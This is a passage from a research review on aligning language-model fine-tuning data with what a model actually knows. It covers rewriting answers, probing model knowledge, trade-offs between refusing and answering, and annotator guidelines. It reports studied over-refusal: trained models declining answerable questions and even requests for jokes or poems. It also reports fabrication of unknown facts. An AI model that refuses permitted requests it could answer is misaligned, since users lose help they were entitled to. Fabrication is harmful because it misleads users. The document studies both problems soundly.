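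The experiment has no data point between 50 and 100 percent known claims, the range developers would most like to know about. The model knew about 79 percent of the factual claims in the original answers, and the results don't show whether raising that to 90 percent would bring most of the benefit or almost none. The sets also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims per answer in the fully matched set and 12.6 in the set with only unknown claims. Longer training answers usually encourage a model to make more claims, so this difference probably worked against the matched set.

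The number of refusals in the training data also has a large effect. When the team kept the usual Recall Rewrite filter but included only 100 refusals, the model declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and the supported share fell from 56.2 to 43.9 percent. Much of the reported gain on biographies therefore came from teaching the model to refuse, and not only from removing unfamiliar claims from its answers.

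### Refusing questions the model could answer

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, call it over-refusal when a model declines a question it would have answered correctly. They distinguish refusing more often from refusing the right questions. Prompting a model to be cautious easily makes it refuse more often, but does little to improve how well its refusals match the questions it would get wrong.

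UnknownBench tests for both kinds of mistake by mixing answerable questions with an equal number that have no answer. The unanswerable questions rest on false premises (FalseQA), ask about invented concepts (NEC) or put invented things into ordinary questions (RefuNQ). Becker and colleagues reported precision and recall for refusals, from which one can calculate how often each model refused answerable and unanswerable questions.

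| Test | Unanswerable questions refused, human answers → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, human answers → Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| NEC | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| RefuNQ | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The matched model refused more of the unanswerable questions on every test, but it also refused about twice as many answerable ones. Recall Rewrite had the best F1 score of the methods tested, but F1 does not count answerable questions that the model answers. Accuracy, which does count them, fell from 72.6 to 70.8 percent on FalseQA and rose by about three to four points on the other two tests. Most of the change came from refusing more often overall, with a modest improvement in distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Questions about invented things are also only a proxy for questions about real facts that a model never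 learned.

Over-refusal spread even to tasks that need hardly any facts. The average score on four benchmarks of general ability fell only from 69.8 to 68.9, with small gains in coding and on TruthfulQA. The largest drop, from 57.5 to 54.3, was on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format. The matched model refused 30 of the benchmark's 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and riddles, and did as well as the other model on the rest. The faulty refusals in the training data included one to "Tell me a funny joke!", and the model seems to have generalized from such examples. The drop in school mathematics, from 83.6 to 81.3, involved no refusals, and the team attributed it to chance variation in training.

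Over-refusal also appears with simpler data, so careless rewriting can't be its only cause. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on short questions, keeping the correct answer where the model could already give it and substituting "I don't know" where it couldn't. Their method selects the most useful "I don't know" examples and gives less weight to those likely to cause over-refusal. With Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it cut wrong answers from 33.2 to 18.3 percent of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 66.8 to 55.3 percent. On Natural Questions (NQ), which was not in the training data, correct answers fell from 40.3 to 21.9 percent.

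Zhu and colleagues found a likely cause of over-refusal in the training updates. They estimated how strongly each "I don't know" example pushed the model to refuse questions it couldn't answer and, separately, questions it could. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, so examples that are good at teaching the model to refuse questions it can't answer also tend to make it refuse questions it can. The team concluded that developers can reduce over-refusal but not eliminate it.

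An earlier paper, *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), attributed the problem to conflicts in the data. The training set may pair one question with an answer and another with a refusal, even though the two look much alike to the model. Picking known examples that the model answers very reliably makes the contrast clearer. When Zhu and colleagues tested this choice on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model got 50.4 percent of questions right and 6.9 percent wrong. With the least reliable of the known examples, it got 64.0 percent right and 25.3 percent wrong. In the PaLM experiment, training on facts the model knew imperfectly helped it recall other facts, but such examples also make it harder to teach a model when to refuse.

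In a more worrying case, *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on 1,000 questions, letting them use both retrieved documents and their own memory. One 3-billion-parameter model, trained with a method called Trust-Align, abstained on 395 answerable questions. These were barely harder than average, since other systems answered them correctly 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for all answerable questions. On the questions it attempted, the model was only about two points more accurate than before its abstention training. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Trust-Align teaches a model to abstain whenever the documents lack the answer, even if the model remembers it. Still, a model can become much more cautious without getting much better at recognizing when to abstain.

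### Cutting doubtful claims or listing them

Long answers allow a compromise between answering and refusing, because a writer can remove the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested this with a method called UNIT-cut. It estimates familiarity from the probabilities the base model gives to alternative words, without asking any questions. The uncertainty of a claim is

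uncertainty = 1 − Πₜ (Sₜ / Aₜ)

At each token t of the claim, Sₜ is the total probability of likely alternatives that keep the meaning, and Aₜ is Sₜ plus the probability of those that contradict it. If the claim gives a city's population as two million and the model assigns just as much probability to three million or ten million, Sₜ / Aₜ is low at that point and the uncertainty is high. UNIT-cut removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims in the training set, however much the model knows. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this cutoff is arbitrary.

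Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on various mixtures of two collections of human answers. Removing claims unfamiliar to the model from the training answers made the models more truthful in all 32 comparisons, with the largest gains for Llama. When Llama was trained on all of LFRQA, a collection of long answers in specialist fields, removing these claims raised the share of true claims in its biographies from 50.2 to 70.5 percent but lowered its informativeness score from 15.6 to 10.0. This score is roughly the percentage of answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model.

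Informativeness fell less consistently, dropping for Llama in every comparison but rising for Qwen in 11 of 16. Wu and colleagues used another language model to judge informativeness and instructed it to ignore whether the answers were true. Invented details therefore counted as much as real ones, so some of the lost informativeness may have been fabrication that was better left out.

The retest by Becker and colleagues, which counted true claims directly, supports that reading. Qwen 3 4B made 5,043 supported claims in biographies after training with UNIT-cut, compared with 5,061 after training on the original answers, while the share of its claims that were supported rose from 36.0 to 45.1 percent. On WildHalu it made slightly more supported claims than before and hardly ever refused. So matching need not remove many true claims, at least when it stops at a moderate gain in accuracy, and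 the heavy losses came with Recall Rewrite, which went further.

Other researchers have found it better to drop claims than whole answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, used a score that rewards both accuracy and the number of correct claims, and gives zero to an answer with no correct claims. Training Qwen 3 8B to abstain lowered its average from 65.6 to 30.2, while training it to leave out unreliable material raised the average to 69.1. Part of the gap is due to the score's heavy penalty for refusals, which FActScore favors. They also labeled reliability by searching for evidence, so the training taught the model which of its claims were true as well as which it was confident in. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) likewise trained a model to drop only its least certain details, and its answers were more informative than those of the alternatives at any given level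 of accuracy.

Wu and colleagues proposed a second method, UNIT-ref, which keeps the whole expert answer and appends a list of the claims the base model was unsure of. An answer about Paris might end with a note that the model is unsure of the city's population. If no claim is uncertain, the note expresses confidence, and if more than ten are, it warns that most of the answer is doubtful.

The answers were about as truthful and informative as those from ordinary SFT, so the method didn't make them worse, but it didn't remove their false claims either. Its value depends on whether the list includes those claims. Wu and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims on the list and the share of true claims left off it. The models scored between about 50 and 55 percent, where 50 is chance. A model could score 55, for example, by flagging 30 percent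 of its false claims and 20 percent of its true ones, in which case a user who checked only the flagged claims would miss most of the errors.

The models did better at listing the claims that their own probabilities marked as uncertain, scoring roughly 57 to 72 percent. But uncertainty is a poor guide to error. Even with the best possible cutoff, the uncertainty scores would have identified false claims with a balanced accuracy of only 57 to 66 percent. Wu and colleagues point out that a model can report its beliefs honestly and still be wrong. For example, the list of uncertain claims would not have included Qwen's figure of 27 percent for dark matter.

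### When the loss is worth accepting

To weigh lost answers against prevented errors, suppose users ask a model 1,000 questions. The model knows the answers to 600 and always gets those right. It guesses on the other 400, and each guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. A right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses λ points.

If expert demonstrations have taught the model always to answer, it gets 640 questions right, 600 that it knows and 40 by lucky guesses, and 360 wrong. If matched demonstrations have taught it to answer exactly what it knows, it gets 600 right and abstains on the other 400, so it loses the 40 lucky guesses but avoids the 360 errors.

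Real models make mistakes about which questions they know the answers to. Suppose the matched model misjudges 10 percent of the questions in each group. It then answers only 540 of those it knows, and attempts 40 of those it doesn't, getting 4 right and 36 wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 640 | 360 | 0 | 640 − 360λ |
| Perfect matching | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
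| Matching with 10% sorting errors | 544 | 36 | 420 | 544 − 36λ |

Perfect matching scores higher than always answering when 600 > 640 − 360λ, or when λ exceeds 40/360 (about 0.11). With sorting errors, λ must exceed 96/324 (about 0.30). If wrong answers carry no penalty, as in an ordinary accuracy benchmark, always answering scores highest.

Both thresholds are low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends that tests state a penalty, and suggests setting it so that answering is worthwhile only above 50, 75 or 90 percent confidence. Answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the penalty, so these levels correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The paper prints 2 for the middle value, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects to 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores commercial question-answering systems with a penalty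 of 4. At that penalty, the model that always answers would score −800 and the imperfectly matched one 400.

But 10 percent is an optimistic error rate. On RefuNQ, the Recall Rewrite model refused 47 percent of the answerable questions and 79 percent of the unanswerable ones. At those refusal rates, a model would get about 326 of the 1,000 questions right and 76 wrong, and λ would have to be above about 1.1 for it to beat a model that answers every question.

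The same calculation works for the *GRAIT* results: divide the correct answers lost by the wrong answers avoided. In one of the eight comparisons, the model lost no correct answers. In the other seven, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1. Matching is therefore easy to justify for questions about drug doses, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a missing one, but harder to justify when a user wants ideas for further reading and can discard a bad one in seconds.

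Choosing more accurately which answers to release would let a model answer more questions with a lower error rate. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to decide which of Qwen 3 14B's answers to release. On TriviaQA it released 30.9 percent of the answers, compared with 20.2 percent for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and the error rate among released answers fell from 23.0 to 14.5 percent. It also beat the filter on a version of Natural Questions, but under the team's penalties it would have scored higher there by never answering.

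## Why matched answers must be remade for each model and how this is automated

Which claims are known depends on the model. Qwen 3 4B gives the wrong share for dark matter, but a larger model may well give the right one. Answers matched to one model can therefore mislead the next, so a developer who wants matched answers has to remake them for each model. Doing this by hand would take far too long, so developers have automated it with knowledge probing, repeatedly asking a model questions to estimate which claims it knows.

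### One answer and three models

Suppose a user asks about the Forth Bridge. An expert answers that it is a railway bridge in Scotland, that it opened in 1890, and that John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. The developer tests its current model, finds that it knows only the first two claims, and changes the answer to "It's a railway bridge in Scotland that opened in 1890. I don't know who designed it." Later the developer reuses this answer to train a successor that knows all three claims and a smaller model that knows only the first.

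| Part of the answer | Smaller sibling | Current model | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a railway bridge in Scotland | Recalls it | Recalls it | Recalls it |
| It opened in 1890 | Can only guess, so learns to fabricate | Recalls it | Recalls it |
| "I don't know who designed it" | True | True | False, so learns to withhold |

If the successor knows everything the current model knew, the facts in the old answers are still safe to use. If the developer had left out the designers, the successor would have learned to give slightly less detail, but it would not have learned anything false about itself. So a developer should recheck the abstentions first when moving to a more knowledgeable model, and the facts when moving to a smaller one.

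A newer model doesn't always know more, however. Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, the same as the largest model in the previous generation, Phi-3. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) shows that after pretraining, Phi-4 beat that model on seven of eight benchmarks but scored 0.7 points lower on the eighth, TriviaQA. The gap on TriviaQA grew to 1.5 points after a further stage that taught Phi-4 to handle longer texts. The team also trained a trial model entirely on text written by other models. It equaled or beat Phi-3 on the same seven benchmarks but scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. General ability is therefore a poor guide to which facts a new model has kept.

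Differences in size matter more. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 showed no sign of having stored 85 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. Answers matched to the larger version would include many facts the smaller one had never stored.

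In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a model on data matched to other models. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat each TriviaQA question ten times and counted the question as known only if all ten answers were right. For known questions, the demonstration was one of the model's own correct answers, and for the rest it was a fixed refusal. They built two more sets the same way from the answers of Mistral 7B and Baichuan 2 7B, and trained a copy of the Llama model on each set. The table gives percentages of all test questions.

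| Data matched to | Right | Wrong | Refused, though known | Refused and not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28.6 | 6.0 | 19.2 | 46.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4 | 3.3 | 27.7 | 50.7 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9 | 1.7 | 36.4 | 53.1 |

With Baichuan's data, the Llama model refused nearly twice as many questions that it knew. One reason is that the other models' sets contained more refusals, which makes any model more cautious. The share of questions the Llama model attempted fell from 34.6 to 10.6 percent, while its accuracy on them rose only from 82.6 to 83.8 percent. If it had only become more cautious, it should have kept the answers it was surest of, and its accuracy should have risen sharply. The model apparently learned from the mismatched data to refuse, but not which questions to refuse.

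This experiment tested only whether a model learns to withhold what it knows. The evidence that a smaller model in the same family would learn to fabricate is indirect, and comes from the experiments that trained models on facts they did not know.

### Llama 3 checks itself against its pretraining text

Meta built probing into the training of Llama 3 in 2024. It wanted this stage of training to teach the model the limits of its knowledge and did not expect it to add new facts. Llama 3 did almost all the work itself:

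1. Meta took a passage from the pretraining text, for example a paragraph about the Forth Bridge.
2. Llama 3 read the passage and wrote a factual question about it, such as "When did the Forth Bridge open?"
3. Llama 3 answered the question several times from memory.
4. Llama 3, now acting as a judge with the passage in front of it, marked each answer right or wrong.
5. Llama 3 also judged how informative each answer was.
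6. If the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, and Meta used it to train the model to decline such questions.

The fifth step picks out the answers that do harm by misleading, such as a confident but wrong "1904". The answer "I'm not certain" doesn't give the year, but it misleads nobody, so the model doesn't need to unlearn it.

The pretraining passage supplies the right answer, so nobody has to look it up. Because the model was trained on that passage, it has seen the fact at least once, so a wrong answer means that it failed to retain or recall the fact. To repeat the process for another model, a developer mainly has to change which model answers in the third step.

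The procedure compares the model's answers with a text, which is slightly different from testing what the model believes. A model that names the same wrong year every time has a false belief, like Qwen's 27 percent for dark matter, but the procedure gives it the same refusal as a model that is guessing. "I don't know" serves the user better than a confident mistake, though it is an odd way to describe a false belief.

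The passage can also be wrong, so Meta added a small amount of labeled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

### Phi-4's rules for answering and refusing

For Phi-4, Microsoft started with trivia questions. Abdin and colleagues found that, without special training, the model almost never answered that it didn't know. When asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name.

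For each trivia question, they ran Phi-4 several times to estimate how often it got the answer right. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal and a bogus version of the question that nobody could answer, along with a refusal for that. In one example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" became the same question about an invented Edgar Greenwood. Three rules determined the demonstrations for SFT:

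| Question | Demonstration |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 was usually right | Correct answer |
| Phi-4 was usually wrong | Refusal |
| Bogus | Refusal |

Two further rules produced preference pairs for DPO. The first ranked the correct answer above a refusal when Phi-4 was sometimes right, and the second ranked a refusal above the wrong answer when it was sometimes wrong. A question with both right and wrong attempts produced both pairs, which together rank a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last. Each pair used only the first five tokens of the responses, which are often enough to show whether the model will answer or decline.

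GPT-4o wrote the refusals in the role of a model that lacked the answer. Saying that the answer was unknown was accurate for Phi-4, which had failed these questions when probed. But the instructions also let GPT-4o add related information that such a model might have. GPT-4o has far more knowledge than Phi-4, so a refusal could contain facts that Phi-4 lacks, and the probe did not test for those.

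Abdin and colleagues tracked Phi-4's results on SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure questions such as how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. They report that the model declined more and more of these questions as training went on and fabricated far less. Its benchmark score also fell, from above 5.4 percent for the base model to 3.7 percent after SFT and 3.0 percent at the end of training.

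The score is an F1, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly, c, with the accuracy on attempted questions. If a is the share of questions attempted, it works out as

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

A final score of 3.0 percent means that Phi-4 answered between 1.5 and 3.0 percent of the questions correctly, depending on how many it attempted. The base model attempted almost every question, so its share of correct answers was about equal to its F1, which was above 5.4 percent. Phi-4 therefore lost at least two-fifths of its correct answers over the full training, and the refusal data were only part of that training.

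Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses. Abdin and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model goes from 6 percent right and 94 percent wrong to 3 percent right, 3 percent wrong and 94 percent refused. Its F1 falls slightly, but it avoids 91 wrong answers for every three right ones it loses. If a right answer scores one point, the change is an improvement whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.03 points.

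After the training, Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a person with a plausible name. This is one of the most familiar kinds of fabrication, and short-answer trivia questions may not be good practice for avoiding it.

Researchers have since used similar methods on models that can consult retrieved documents, for which what counts as known can change with each search. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-tuning, which finds the questions a model gets wrong and pairs them with refusals. It also trains models on prompts that include helpful or unhelpful passages, and the target is a refusal when the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

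### What it costs to do this again

The Llama 3 and Phi-4 procedures are used to decide whether to answer a whole question. Recall Rewrite needs many more checks because it removes individual unknown claims from longer answers. Becker and colleagues published what they paid to process 3,468 examples for Qwen 3 4B with GPT-5-mini.

| Step | Cost | Needed again for a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting answers into claims | $1.98 | No |
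| Writing the probing questions | $27.64 | No |
| Checking the base model's answers | $10.92 | Yes |
| Rewriting the demonstrations | $3.44 | Yes |
| Total | $43.98 | $14.36 |

The claims and questions depend only on the human answers, so the $29.62 spent on them should be a one-time cost. Making matched answers costs about 1.3 cents per example for the first model and about 0.4 cents for each later one. At those rates, a million examples would cost about $12,700 for the first model and $4,100 for each later one.

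These figures leave out the cost of running the base model, which had to produce ten answers for each of 39,853 claims, about 400,000 in all. A million similar examples would need about 115 million answers. Short answers from a model with 4 billion parameters are cheap, but for a very large model this could easily become the main expense. Calderon and colleagues estimate that fully testing a leading commercial model on their 2,150 facts costs about $500, or 23 cents per fact. At that price, checking all the claims in the OpenAssistant answers would cost about $9,300. But their test was much more thorough than Recall Rewrite's, and they note that using fewer questions or fewer answers per question would make it much cheaper.

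Even the higher figure is small compared with the cost of training a large model. Quality is a more serious obstacle than cost. Good probing questions are harder to write when an answer combines many facts with reasoning and unstated assumptions. Becker and colleagues tested Recall Rewrite only on the opening exchanges of English conversations, and they consider it more useful as a precise diagnostic tool than as a complete method for preparing training data.

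The rewriting can also spoil an answer. One user typed a line from the song "What Is Love", and the volunteer asked whether the user wanted to know more about it. The rewritten answer still asked about "the song" but no longer said which one. In a programming answer, the removal of one claim about a language feature led GPT-5-mini to rewrite the program itself. A team can check 3,000 answers for such mistakes, but not a million. The rewriting must also be repeated for each new model, which creates new mistakes to look for.

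### Similar totals from two different models

Becker and colleagues also applied Recall Rewrite to the base version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Qwen knew 31,654 of the same 39,853 claims (79.4 percent), and OLMo knew 32,168 (80.7 percent). These similar totals do not mean that one set of matched answers would do for both models.

Two models with similar scores can still miss different claims. If Qwen missed every claim that OLMo missed, the two models disagreed about only 514 claims. If they never missed the same claim, they disagreed about 15,884, or 40 percent of the total. If their knowledge was unrelated, they would disagree about roughly 32 percent.

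The real figure is probably well below that, since both models learned from large amounts of public text and famous facts are easy for both. But even if the models disagreed on only 10 percent of the claims, that would be more than one claim per demonstration. Becker and colleagues report only the totals, but they released the results for every claim, so anyone could count the overlap.

The two models appear to have behaved differently. OLMo's answers supported the claim being tested 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.5 percent for Qwen. OLMo's answers also contradicted the claims slightly more often, while a quarter of Qwen's were unrelated to them. Despite these differences, the totals after filtering were nearly equal.

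Matching also had different effects on the two models. In biographies, Recall Rewrite raised the share of OLMo's claims that were true from 37.3 to 47.3 percent, half the gain it produced for Qwen. After this training, OLMo declined to write 120 of the 500 biographies, while Qwen declined 252. The two training sets contained almost the same number of refusals, 292 and 302, so that number can't explain the difference. A developer can't assume that a recipe tested on one model will make another equally cautious.

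### How far to trust a probe

The share of claims a model "knows" depends heavily on the rule the developer uses to classify them. When Becker and colleagues tightened Recall Rewrite's default rule, so that both answers had to support the claim on at least three of the five questions, Qwen's known share fell from 79.4 to 53.6 percent. When they in effect ignored contradictions, it rose to 84.7 percent. Changing the rule can thus shift the known share by 31 points for the same model and answers, while the two models differed by only 1.3 points.

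No setting is obviously correct. In a comparison that held the number of training refusals at 100, 49.8 percent of the claims in Qwen's biographies were true under the strictest rule, compared with 43.9 percent under the default. On WildHalu, the strictest rule hardly changed accuracy, and the model made 13 percent fewer true claims.

Small changes in a prompt can matter too. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six ways of detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, using multiple-choice questions. They added typing errors or extra spaces, shuffled the answer options, or put a solved example before the question. None of these changes should affect what the model knows. To see whether a method still flagged the same questions as unknown, they measured the overlap

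overlap = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

where R₁ and R₂ are the sets of questions flagged before and after the change. An overlap of 1 means that the two sets are identical.

One method asks the model whether its own answer was correct. With Mistral 7B, the method's score for detecting gaps stayed at about 0.50 when the team made small changes to the questions. But when they shuffled the answer options, the overlap between the questions flagged before and after was only 0.46. If the method flagged the same number of questions each time, more than a third of the flagged questions changed. This is the exam problem again, but with a single model, and a developer who looked only at the score would miss it.

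Other results were worse. A second method asks the model whether it needs more information. After seeing one solved example in which the answer was "No", Mistral also tended to answer "No", and the overlap fell to 0.02. On another benchmark, two methods agreed on only 7 percent of the questions. Using a larger model did not reliably help, since some methods were less consistent at 70 billion parameters than at 3 billion.

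These findings don't transfer directly to the methods used for Llama 3, Phi-4 or Recall Rewrite, which all use open questions and compare several answers. The evidence for that kind of probing is more reassuring. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models about the same facts in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one more natural, and found no significant difference in 104 statistical tests. But they compared the overall distribution of scores, and Zhao and colleagues showed that overall results can stay stable even when the particular facts a model appears to know change.

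The direction of a question did make a difference. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74 percent when the question reversed it. Reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognize answers they failed to produce. A probe that uses questions in only one direction will therefore misclassify some claims.

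A matched answer could be limited to facts the model has stored or to facts it can recall, a distinction Calderon and colleagues draw. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. They counted a fact as known if the model answered each of four questions about it, two in each direction, correctly more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but models of this class failed to recall 26 to 34 percent without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited Wikipedia pages, but could directly recall only 63.3 percent of those.

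A probe like Meta's would classify many of these failures as ignorance, and the model would be trained to refuse. The refusals would accurately reflect what the model can do at that moment, but the training could also teach it to refuse questions whose answers it has stored. Calderon and colleagues think training after pretraining might instead improve recall. The PaLM experiment gives this idea some support, since the facts that the model got right only some of the time were the most useful to train on.

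Letting a model reason before it answers also changes what it can recall. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. The same weights can therefore require two sets of matched answers, one for replying at once and one for reasoning first. A developer who tests what a model knows without reasoning, then releases it with reasoning switched on, will have trained it to refuse questions it could have answered.

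## What laboratories tell the people who write demonstrations

A developer can test what a model knows, but the person writing a demonstration usually has only a prompt, the developer's instructions, and perhaps a search engine. In the published instructions, developers mostly ask writers to get the facts right. Several also explain what to do when a writer doesn't know something, which is usually to look it up or choose another prompt. They rarely mention what the model knows, except in guidance on how the finished assistant should behave.

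### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote nearly nine in ten of those prompts.

That number overstates how much writing was done. Many of the contractors' prompts included worked examples of a task, and Ouyang and colleagues made several training examples from one instruction by changing which worked examples they showed. The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. An 18-token answer may contain a fact the model never learned, but it can't contain dozens of them, as a biography can. OpenAI also labeled 27 percent of the training prompts as closed-domain,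 meaning that the facts should come from the prompt. The short answers and closed-domain prompts probably limited how much these demonstrations could teach GPT-3 to make things up.

OpenAI chose its contractors by four criteria: whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, whether they agreed about which answers were better, how well they wrote demonstrations for sensitive prompts, and which topics or cultural groups they said they could judge sensitive speech about. None of these criteria tested subject knowledge or fact-checking skill. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, seven had a master's degree and none had a doctorate.

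The paper prints part of the contractors' instructions for judging answers, not for writing them. The full version is in the project's online repository, OpenAI's *following-instructions-human-feedback*, as the instructions for the final evaluations. They define a truthful answer as one that is accurate and doesn't mislead. A summary, for example, should add nothing to the source text. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should say that she didn't. "It's not totally clear" is a bad reply, so expressing doubt is a fault when the facts are settled.

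For these evaluations, OpenAI told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. They could make an exception if one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. For labeling the training data, however, OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness first. A contractor who is unsure of a date can't tell from either order of priorities whether to look it up, leave it out or write that the assistant doesn't know.

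One of the paper's sample prompts is "Look up 'cowboy' on Google and give me the results." A contractor could do that in seconds, but GPT-3 had no way to search. A demonstration with real search results would satisfy the user and meet the expert standard, but it would also teach the model to invent results when it is next asked to search.

### Guides for raters, employees and volunteers

Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, drew partly on OpenAI's public guide. His raters compared two chatbot answers on a scale from 1 (the first is much better) to 8 (the second is much better). If they didn't know the topic, they could do "some light research" or skip the task. Lambert defined a helpful answer as the one the rater personally found more useful. He listed two common faults, only promising to do the task and turning the answer into an unrequested conversation between a human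 and an AI. He didn't list factual errors. Under these rules, a rater comparing two biographies could easily prefer the one with more invented dates.

Skipping unfamiliar topics makes sense for raters, who need to recognize a good answer, but works less well for writers, who then write mostly about what they know best. A specialist in medieval poetry who answers only questions about it will make few mistakes, but will often state facts that a model never learned.

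Databricks, a data and AI company, used a rule like this in 2023 when its employees wrote the demonstrations for its chatbot Dolly. Thousands of them produced more than 15,000 prompts and answers. Halfway through, Databricks let employees answer one another's questions, and asked them to choose only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly. It told them not to use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia, which they could consult for some kinds of task. Databricks kept the guidelines short so that employees would complete more tasks, and acknowledged that employees might follow the guidelines less rigorously as a result.

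The choice of questions therefore depended on who worked there. Ali Ghodsi, the company's chief executive, acknowledged in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) that the writers included "very few doctors, very few musicians". An engineer's answer about databases might include details the model had never learned, while basic medical facts it knew well might not come up.

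Limiting writers to Wikipedia does not ensure that their answers stay within a model's knowledge. Developers commonly use Wikipedia for pretraining, but a model does not necessarily retain the facts in the articles it was trained on. The smallest Gemma 3 model had apparently failed to store most of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested.

The most detailed of these guides is for OpenAssistant, a project organized by the German nonprofit LAION. LAION's *Guidelines* ask volunteers to give only information that credible sources have verified, to warn the user about anything unverified, and not to dodge a question unless answering would break another rule. LAION also encouraged prompt writers to ask things they might ask a search engine or a specialist. So one volunteer might ask a specialist's question, and another might look up the answer in a reliable source. The model then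 learns to answer as if it had looked up the source too.

For medicine, law and other risky subjects, LAION asked volunteers to add that the assistant, as a language model, can make mistakes. A writer can truthfully say this without testing the model, because every language model can make mistakes. But the same warning accompanies facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, so the warning can't teach the model to tell them apart.

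LAION tells writers not to include information the assistant can't access, such as the current weather. This rule doesn't cover facts that one model may have learned and another may not.

LAION told the volunteers who ranked answers to place a reply that admits to not knowing below a correct reply and above an incorrect one. It gave writers no matching rule about when to say "I don't know".

### What the Model Spec says about uncertainty

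OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it intended to use the first draft as guidelines for researchers and AI trainers working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. It also planned to explore how far models could learn from the document directly. OpenAI (2025) wrote the overview of the October 2025 version mainly for human readers and the rest as instructions to the model, but in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it said the document's primary audience is people, including its own employees.

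The Model Spec often tells "the assistant" what to do when it is uncertain, and the effect of these instructions depends on whether a model or a human writer follows them. For example, the assistant should leave out a nonessential detail if it is uncertain about it. A model that follows this instruction drops what it can't reliably recall, but a human writer who follows it literally will drop what the writer is unsure of, which the model may know perfectly well.

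In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the assistant is less sure or a mistake would do more harm. The assistant should round figures it is unsure of, so when a user asks about large animals that went extinct in the last ice age, OpenAI accepts "over 100 species" but not "127 species". OpenAI also rejects excessive doubt. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another, the assistant should give the reported reasons and mention that neither company has confirmed them, rather than dismiss the whole question as speculation.

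Two of the examples depend on what the model has memorized. Both ask for an MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters that a fixed procedure computes from a text. A model that can't run the procedure must remember the hash or guess, and a guess has almost no chance of being right. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so OpenAI wants the model to state it, and counts adding "If I remember correctly" as a minor fault. For the hash of "gremlin", OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't sure and recommend a tool.

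Any writer with a computer can find both hashes in a second, so the two answers differ only because of what the model knows. Writers can follow this example because the cases are extreme. One hash is all over the web, and the other is effectively a random string that few people have ever needed. The designers of the Forth Bridge are somewhere in between, and the example doesn't show a writer how to tell whether a particular model knows who they were.

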